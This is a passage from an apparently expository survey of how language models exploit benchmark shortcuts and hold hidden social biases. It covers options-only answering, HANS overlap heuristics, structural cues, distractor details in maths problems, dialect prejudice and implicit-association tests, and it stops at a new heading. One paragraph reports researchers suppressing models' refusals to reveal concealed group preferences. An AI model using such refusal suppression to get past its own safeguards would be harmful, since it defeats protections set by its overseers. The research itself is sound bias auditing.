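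Shortcuts don't explain all of this difference. The options also show how specific an answer should be, and ruling out wrong diagnoses is a legitimate use of medical knowledge. But in practice, nobody provides a list of four diagnoses that is guaranteed to include the right one, so the lower figure better indicates how a model would do without that help.

### Guessing the hidden question

Even when a model does use the options, its method may be reasonable. Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC items without the questions. One item's options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable option, inferred that the question was probably about renewable resources, and chose trees, which was correct. This requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

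Other answers had much weaker grounds. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

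When a model tried to work out the hidden question and answered correctly, the question it proposed matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it tried but answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. This suggests that many of the correct answers came from reconstructing the question and answering it.

The figures could also be explained by a model choosing trees because they are the odd one out, then making up a question to fit, which would often be the right one. A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer, although these models passed some basic checks of whether it did.

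Models may also remember the questions, since many benchmark questions are on the internet and may have been in the training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked their models to reconstruct medical questions from the options, and the strongest succeeded about a quarter of the time. The models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Neither result shows whether a model remembered a question or inferred it from the options. But memory of this kind is unlikely to explain most of the scores, because every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

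*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used the distinction between good and shallow guesses to audit 12 benchmarks. Its software has three language models answer each item from the options alone and then propose the hidden question. It records a shortcut only if the answer is right and another language model judges the proposed question wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but the software flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it flagged 31%.

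The 6% is probably too low, because the software also clears an item if a model picked the answer from a superficial cue and then produced a matching question, or if it had memorized the item. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The 83% is too high because it counts every good inference as a flaw.

Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the 12 benchmarks' combined ranking of ten models. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which model is better, but less useful to someone who needs to know how good a model is, because a cue that helps all ten models raises their scores without changing their order.

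## Tests in which the cue points to the wrong answer

A challenge set tests whether a model that sees the whole input relies on a suspected shortcut. Researchers write its items so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as it did for the ten awkward pairs in the hundred-item example.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models predict entailment from shared words. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could label this pair correctly just because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It would then wrongly predict entailment for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

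### Three shortcuts based on shared words

HANS tests three versions of this shortcut. A model using the overlap shortcut predicts that a premise implies any sentence made up of its words, in any order. With the subsequence shortcut, the model predicts this for any unbroken run of the premise's words, and with the constituent shortcut, for any complete grammatical unit in the premise, such as a clause.

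| Shortcut | Pair it labels correctly | Pair it labels wrongly | MultiNLI training examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 and 72 |
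| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 and 58 |

The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. In about 2,400 of the 392,702 training examples, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and 89% of these examples are labelled "entailment". A model that always gave them that label would get only 261 wrong, less than 0.1% of all training examples, so the errors would have little effect on its training loss or its score on an ordinary test.

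Even those 261 exceptions may not keep a model from using the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by keeping the first shortcut and learning a second one about negation.

### How four models did on HANS

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either direction, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. For items that depend on how a particular verb works, they used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

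"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and the fourth was BERT. On ordinary MultiNLI items, their accuracy ranged from 67% to 84%. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was usually below 10%.

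Guessing would have given 50%, so the models' lower scores show that they were making the specific mistake that relying on the shortcuts would produce, rather than just being confused by unfamiliar sentences. BERT did best on misleading overlap items, but its results varied by sentence type. It got 39% right when the premise had two subjects joined by "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't imply "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

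HANS is hard for people too. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76%, although workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI in earlier research. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were probably not using the same shortcuts as the models.

### Data or architecture

A model might fail on HANS because its design cannot represent the necessary grammar or because its training examples never required it. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the examples. Earlier research had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a collection as small as MultiNLI was unlikely to have erased that ability. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed to reject a pair with subject and object swapped,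 but had not learned to use it for inference.

Architecture still mattered, since the model that used grammatical analysis did better on misleading subsequence and constituent items than two of the others trained on the same data. MultiNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the shortcuts, and a suitable architecture can learn from that evidence.

To test their explanation, the researchers added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that the model without word order still failed where order was essential. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items barely changed.

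The models might have memorised the 30 templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT still did well on sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", which it had not seen in the added examples. But it got 0% on passive sentences that do imply their active versions, probably because all the passive sentences in the added data were non-entailments and BERT had learned this pattern as a new shortcut. On a separate collection of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the added examples helped greatly with short sentences and modestly with long ones.

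The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than BERT, on computer-generated examples selected so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other example did. As training went on, accuracy on items with misleading overlap dropped towards zero. Training on generated examples without this selection had no such consistent effect.

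### Identical training runs with different results

The first HANS results for BERT came from a single trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, each time from the same pretrained parameters. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting values of the small final layer that produces the label.

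All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary items, and any two agreed on 93% of the labels on average. But their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The original 0% was therefore partly bad luck, but the weakness was general. The best model got only 55% of all misleading overlap items right, and no model got more than 24% of the misleading subsequence or constituent items right.

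The researchers attribute this to the many local minima at which training can end, which are parameter settings that no small adjustment improves. D'Amour and colleagues would call this training procedure underspecified.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives some evidence that the runs had learned different methods. It compares the five models that did best on misleading overlap items with the five that did worst, by testing blends, which are models whose parameters lie between those of two trained models. Blends of two shortcut-using models worked well, but blends of a shortcut-using model and a better one tended to do worse than either. There would be no obvious reason for these different results if all the models had used the same method with varying skill. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the challenge test, even if the code and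 data are the same.

### Newer models on HANS

An overall HANS score near 50% is ambiguous. Half of the items are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores about the same as one that guesses. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) also reports how often its fine-tuned BERT gave each answer. The model scored 52% and labelled 94.7% of the items "entailment", so it must have got about 97% of the entailments right and about 7% of the other items, as a model using the shortcuts would.

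Results from prompted models are harder to interpret. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the 530-billion-parameter model scored 52% without worked examples in the prompt and 73% with several. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in six Llama and Mistral models that had only been through pretraining, with even one worked example raising accuracy considerably. A few examples can hardly teach a model English grammar, so the lower scores were probably due partly to the models failing to identify the task from the prompt. The examples may also have shown them that shared words do not guarantee entailment.

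GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 82% without worked examples in the tests by Min and colleagues. That is far better than BERT did, but below GPT-4o's 91% on MultiNLI. Some small models remain near chance. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, scored 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Neither result shows how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

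Shared words also mislead embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even embedding models trained to measure similarity of meaning have trouble when two texts share most of their words but differ in one attribute or relation. A model's average score on standard evaluations may improve while these errors persist, so the evaluations can miss them.

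### Sentence structure as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested a different cue under controlled conditions: the structure of a sentence, described as its sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If questions about geography usually have this structure, a model might learn to name a country in response to any question that has it, even when the words make that answer wrong.

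The researchers took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a collection based on Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure and kept the wording neutral, so that only the structure and the names indicated the subject area. One structure linked a place to its country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such sentences.

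They then tested the models on five variants of each prompt, first with the sentence structure that went with the fact in training and then with a structure from another subject area. For example, they put a place and its country into a sentence built for literary genres. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The questions about Paris are illustrations, and the actual prompts used the neutral sentences.

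| Variant | Illustration | Structure from the same area | Structure from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | Where is Paris located? | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53–84% | 44–63% |

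With the exact wording, accuracy dropped by 41 to 54 percentage points when the structure came from another area, even though the facts were the same. Larger models were affected at least as much. The models gave the original answer nearly as often when antonyms had changed the sentence's meaning as when synonyms had preserved it.

The results do not fit either of two explanations based on memorisation. If the models had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, they should have answered "France" in any structure, and accuracy would not have fallen. If they had memorised whole training sentences, replacing words with synonyms should have caused errors.

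Random words with the right parts of speech led to the expected answer at most 24% of the time, so the models needed a reasonably normal sentence as well as the right structure. The researchers made the link between structure and subject area much stricter than it would be in ordinary text, so their experiment shows that models can learn this cue, but not how often they do so from ordinary data.

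Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection that turns datasets into instructions using fixed templates. When they reworded the prompts for a sentiment task with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on templates they classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

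The way the researchers sorted the templates weakens this evidence. They did not know which combinations a model had seen in training, so they classed a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording. If the model had failed, they classed the template as belonging to another area. A prompt that has already failed will often fail again after minor rewording, whatever the reason, so this method would produce some gap even if structure played no role. The researchers also excluded items that a model got right with every template, which makes the gap larger. They could confirm that OLMo had trained on these tasks but not that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had, and they describe the results for those two as speculative. They tested no reasoning models.

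### Irrelevant details in maths problems

Some challenge tests add a misleading detail to a problem that a model can otherwise solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the total, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

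Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The drop was also substantial for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail usually did not help, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the training data contained similar problems in which such a detail did call for subtraction. They concluded that the models were matching patterns and could not reason formally.

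They supported this conclusion with a second experiment that changed only the names and numbers in 100 problems. Most models did worse on the new versions. But *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the analysis for 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. Only two models appeared to rely purely on patterns from their training data. These findings do not cover the tests with irrelevant details.

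More recent open-weight models often cope well with irrelevant information, at least in logic problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to four-step deductions. Most models were still reliable with 32 extra rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, made no errors with 128. But Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% accuracy with 32, and a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. An unrelated rule may also be easier to ignore than a detail in an arithmetic problem that looks like something to subtract, such as the five small kiwis.

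The general conclusion that language models only match patterns no longer holds. Models have since proved theorems that were open problems, and a computer program checked some of the proofs step by step. The models could not have found those proofs from surface cues alone. But a model that can reason may still use a shortcut on a task where the shortcut usually works.

### Other reasons for a low or high score

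*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes models that do badly on a task from models that seem to do well until someone makes a small change to it. A challenge set is meant to reveal the second kind, but the change may also make the task harder or remove information a competent solver would need. In the kiwi problem, a pupil might subtract the small kiwis because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

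In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on benchmark questions that a language model had rewritten without changing their meaning. On the college-level questions of MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The researchers concluded that models depend more on surface wording than on abstract knowledge of language.

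One of their examples suggests another explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewritten version changed this to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the subject might hesitate too. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve technical terms but did not do so here. On clinical questions that the models answered in their own words, the effect of synonyms was not statistically significant for 14 of the 23 models.

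The same doubt applies to *Caliper* (2026), which replaces familiar words in questions about causes and hypothetical events. Nine leading models lost an average of 30 points on one benchmark and 18 on another. Part of this loss probably reflects reliance on familiar wording. But anyone predicting what happens when a glass falls needs to know that it is a glass, so using the word is not necessarily a shortcut.

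A good score can be misleading as well. When Min and colleagues added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompts, its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The outlines exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helped on HANS because the difficult items there are non-entailments. An evaluator who looked only at HANS would have wrongly concluded that the model's reasoning had improved.

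### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

HANS tests only for the three shortcuts its designers anticipated, so a model that passes may still be using others. For instance, it might associate the word "sleeping" with contradiction, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did.

Contrast sets reduce the need to guess the shortcut in advance. To make one, an expert changes each of a group of ordinary test items just enough to reverse the correct answer. Srikanth and Rudinger made a similar edit when they moved the girl on the ox from a green field to the Sahara. Any cue the edit leaves in place now points to the wrong answer, whether or not the expert knew about it. A model's failure then shows that something is wrong, but not which cue is responsible. The method also takes skilled work, and it can miss a cue that the edits happen to remove.

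Software can search for cues more systematically. The program by Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns that lists of single words cannot capture, such as the relative lengths of the premise and hypothesis. Training that corrected for these patterns improved BERT's results on items where overlap is misleading. But the program looks for patterns that correlate with the labels in a particular dataset, so it would miss any associations that a model learned in pretraining and that have no connection with those labels.

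## Stereotypes in learned associations and in judgements of dialect

Some associations language models learn in pretraining are social stereotypes. Researchers can look for them without involving a real decision, by measuring whether a model associates certain words more strongly with one group of people than with another.

### Word vectors

The earliest measurements of this kind used word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that stand for words. Software learns the numbers from text, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Some relations between words then become arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic also produces stereotypes, and put one of them in their title, *Man is to Computer Programmer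 as Woman is to Homemaker?*

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a systematic test. They adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words by pressing keys and tend to respond faster to pairings they associate. Vectors have no reaction times, so the adapted test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. As *Bias in AI systems* explains, it compares two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, with two sets of attributes, such as career and family words. Each name w gets a score:

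s(w) = average similarity to the career words − average similarity to the family words

The effect size is then

d = (mean s of men's names − mean s of women's names) / standard deviation of s over all names

Suppose "John" has an average similarity of 0.35 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, so its score is 0.15. Suppose "Paul" scores 0.05, "Amy" −0.05 and "Lisa" −0.15. The male names then average 0.10 and the female names −0.10. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.11, so d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for two groups of equal size. If the male and female names had the same average score, d would be zero.

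Caliskan and colleagues used real vectors to reproduce many of the associations that the psychological test finds in people, including a link between African American names and unpleasant words. The vectors get these associations from which words appear near each other. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* notes that words for women occur near nursing and family words more often than words for men do, and that many such patterns also appear in children's books and television shows.

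A link between women and nursing partly reflects who works as a nurse, but facts about employment can't explain why certain names are associated with unpleasant words. Neither result shows how a system would use the association. These word vectors are also the same in every sentence, whereas a modern language model represents a word differently depending on its context. The developer may also keep those representations secret. Later tests therefore mostly use a model's outputs.

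### The same message in two dialects

In the 1960s, sociolinguists began playing people recordings in two languages or dialects and asking what the speakers were like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this "matched guise" method for language models. Its prompts never mentioned race and used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

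The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gives the score for an adjective x over n pairs of tweets as

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | AAE version) / p(x | SAE version) ]

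If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Because the score uses a ratio, an adjective does not score higher just because it is common.

The 37 adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three models from before 2021, the five adjectives most strongly linked to AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". In GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts mentioned Black people explicitly, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with dialect covert and those with a named race overt.

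The covert associations resembled the human stereotypes of 1933 most and those of 2012 least. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these associations are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. The comparison is not exact, because the human participants picked adjectives for a named group, while the models judged the writers of particular tweets. People might have given harsher answers if they had been asked about the same tweets.

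The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4 or 5% less probable after text in AAE. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links to AAE, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. Differences in these links accounted for about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige. The relation was not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, which strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment.

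The prompt stated that someone was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as that person's words, and ended with "He should be" for the model to complete. The researchers took as the model's verdict whichever of "convicted" and "acquitted" was more probable, after correcting for each word's probability without the tweet. They did the same for life and death sentences in a murder case, and for high and low IQ.

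| Model | Convicted: AAE / SAE | Sentenced to death: AAE / SAE | Low IQ: AAE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% / 63.6% | 39.4% / 29.2% | 58.7% / 53.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% / 60.9% | 33.4% / 30.0% | 72.1% / 60.4% |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1% / 13.0% | 72.8% / 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% / 34.5% | 41.0% / 30.2% | 36.7% / 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% / 35.3% | 10.5% / 6.2% | 94.5% / 83.0% |
| All | 68.7% / 62.1% | 27.7% / 22.8% | 67.0% / 60.3% |

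The figures include a second set of tweets that were not translations of each other. Only the differences between dialects mean much, because the rates are fairly arbitrary. Conviction rates for the writers of AAE tweets ranged from 37% to 94% across four sizes of GPT-2. The overall conviction rates mostly reflect the older models, which the researchers tested in several sizes, and they understate the gap in GPT-4, which was 14.5 percentage points. The smaller RoBERTa and one of the smaller versions of T5 were exceptions, choosing the death sentence less often for AAE.

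### Dialect or merely unusual text

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a model reacts badly to any dialect, or to any nonstandard text. They calculated a stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives that people chose in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives. On the same set of stories, the strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, though the last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

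The researchers also added random errors to the SAE tweets. These tweets were much harder for the models to predict than real AAE, but the stereotype strength was only about half as large (0.048 compared with 0.097), so difficulty with the text can't be the main cause of the stereotyping. Single grammatical features also had an effect. "She be drinking" gave a strength of 0.111 relative to "she's usually drinking", while a made-up error, "he am going", had no effect.

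These results are good evidence that the models have associations specific to AAE. They also suggest that part of the effect comes from nonstandard writing in general, although some of the random errors resembled AAE. The comparisons with other dialects and with random errors covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so they don't show whether the same is true of GPT-4.

### Larger models and human feedback

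Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. Overt stereotype strength fell from 0.088 in the smallest T5 model to −0.091 in the largest, while covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113.

The trend was not uniform. Covert strength was 0.087 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.089 in the largest, and overt strength barely changed either. The group of very large models contained only GPT-3.5, which had also been through feedback training, so its result could reflect size, feedback training or both.

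To study the effect of feedback training, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had no such training. GPT-3's top adjectives for Black people were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". Overt stereotype strength fell from 0.135 to −0.119. Covert strength went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change small enough to be due to chance. Feedback training therefore seems to have left the covert stereotypes roughly unchanged, and the gap between the two kinds widened because the overt stereotypes became more favourable.

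Hofmann and colleagues describe this as obscuring racism on the surface, but it can happen without any intent to conceal. A prompt that names a race and a prompt written in a dialect can bring out different learned associations, and training can change one set without changing the other. Developers know about overt racism and remove much of it by filtering data and collecting feedback, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally.

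Feedback may even strengthen a language model's bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts closer to African American English and often preferred the alternative. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to move away from the dialect.

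### Models that pass explicit bias tests

Direct and indirect tests also disagree in cases other than race and dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests (*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, 2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025). One test has questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether a model relies on a stereotype instead. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

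The researchers then gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each. Their measure for two names, here Julia and Ben, is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men) − 1

The bias score is 0 when the words are split evenly between the two labels and 1 when the split is perfectly stereotyped. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", including five in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", including five in science and mathematics. The bias is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", for a bias of 1.

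Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found statistically significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The racial bias with colour words may come partly from phrases such as "a black mood", which have nothing to do with people. When names replaced the colour words, the bias was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. Forcing a model to choose also exaggerates weak preferences. If a model slightly favours "black" for every negative word and always writes its most probable answer, its bias will be 1. The measure therefore shows the direction of an association better than its strength.

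Psychologists have long disagreed about the human version of the test too, partly because people's scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that the scores reflect regularities in a person's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. This account fits language models well, since they learn from regularities in text.

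More recent models still show these associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and reports an average score of 0.38. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47, ChatGPT-4o 0.45 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found higher scores in larger models.

Refusals can also hide an association. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models which of ten groups was most likely to fit a role, such as a strong job candidate or a scammer. Llama 2 13B declined more than 80% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the refusals, the models answered nearly every question, and all ten favoured some groups over others. One Qwen model disproportionately chose overweight people for most of the negative roles. Bias had no clear relation to model size.

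Suppressing refusals alters the model, so the preferences could be a side effect. However, Himelstein and colleagues found that one model's scores on a standard bias test stayed about the same after the change. One can also fairly object that refusing is the right response to such a question, and that an answer the model never gives harms nobody. The same association could still harm a job applicant if it affects a task that the model doesn't refuse, but *Silenced Biases* did not test whether it does.

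### Judging two messages side by side

Employers usually compare applicants, but Hofmann and colleagues gave the models one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether comparison matters. Three newer models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulateness, either alone or next to its counterpart.

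The researchers measured effect size by dividing the average difference in ratings between the dialects by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets separately, they favoured SAE on nearly every trait, but many effects were modest. Effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness and were below 0.2 for determination. The gaps generally grew when the models compared tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by 52% on average, and only its effect for determination stayed small. Other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently.

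A test with separate ratings may underestimate the bias in a system that ranks people. But a test that compares the same message in two dialects may exaggerate it, because dialect is then the only difference, and two applicants rarely send the same message. Some of the traits are also ambiguous. A low rating for articulateness might partly reflect a tweet's departures from standard grammar, but those departures don't justify a low rating for intelligence.

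In the side-by-side test, stating which dialect each tweet was in made the gap even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found that overt prompts gave more positive results. But the overt prompts in Hofmann and colleagues' study named a race, while those in Kondapally and colleagues' study named a dialect. Both results could be right if feedback training improved what models write about Black people without changing how they rate AAE.

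### From an association to a harm

The court cases in the dialect experiment were unlike real trials. The only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with the crime, and the model had to favour one of two words. With a full case file, the effect of dialect might disappear, or it might decide the close cases. Hofmann and colleagues accept that the tasks are artificial, but reply that the same prejudice could already affect real decisions, for example when an employer's software reads applicants' social-media posts. That makes the harm plausible, but the experiment can't show how large it would be.

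The paired tweets also differ in more than dialect. The translations spell out abbreviations and tidy the punctuation. One replaces a slur with "guy", and another changes "finna" ("about to") to "finally". The unpaired tweets differ in topic as well. The tests of single grammatical features avoid these problems and still showed stereotypes, but only in the older models. Topic can't explain the difference in convictions, since the gap was larger for the paired tweets (8.5 points) than for the unpaired ones (2.7). For death sentences, the gap was larger for the unpaired tweets (8.5 points) than for the paired ones (3.0), so the content of the tweets may have contributed there.

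Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a more general objection in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that many papers were vague about why the measured behaviour was harmful, and to whom. They argued that studies should state this because readers can't tell from a "bias" score alone what is wrong. They distinguished harms of allocation, where a system distributes jobs or other resources unfairly, from harms of representation, where it demeans a group or fails to recognise it.

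Hofmann and colleagues meet this demand fairly well, since they name both kinds of harm and the people who would suffer them. Other measurements are harder to interpret. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested gave higher probabilities to standard English continuations, even after a passage in AAE. When the models had to choose a continuation, Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 picked the AAE one 63.4% of the time. A preference for standard English makes Phi-4 the worse choice for a writer who wants help finishing a story in AAE. But the same preference can be harmless when someone asks about a tax form, because they may want a reply in standard English and find an imitation of their dialect insulting.

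Bai and colleagues tested whether models' associations predict their decisions. They had each model write short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a white job candidate, and then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. Across all tasks, the models' choices disadvantaged marginalised groups more often than chance, though the bias was weaker than in the word test. The models declined to answer about 20% of the time. The word test predicted these choices better than measures based on word vectors did.

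This is the best evidence here that the associations matter for decisions, but the researchers had designed the decisions to match the stereotypes in the word test. Even so, bias increased with model size in the word test but not in the decisions. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will treat job applicants therefore has to test it on applications, for instance by changing only the name.

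## Audits that change one personal attribute in an application

A correspondence audit tests for discrimination by submitting applications that differ only in a personal attribute, such as the race that an applicant's name suggests, and comparing the responses. Social scientists developed the method to study employers. It also suits opaque language models because it doesn't require access to their internals.

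### From employers to models

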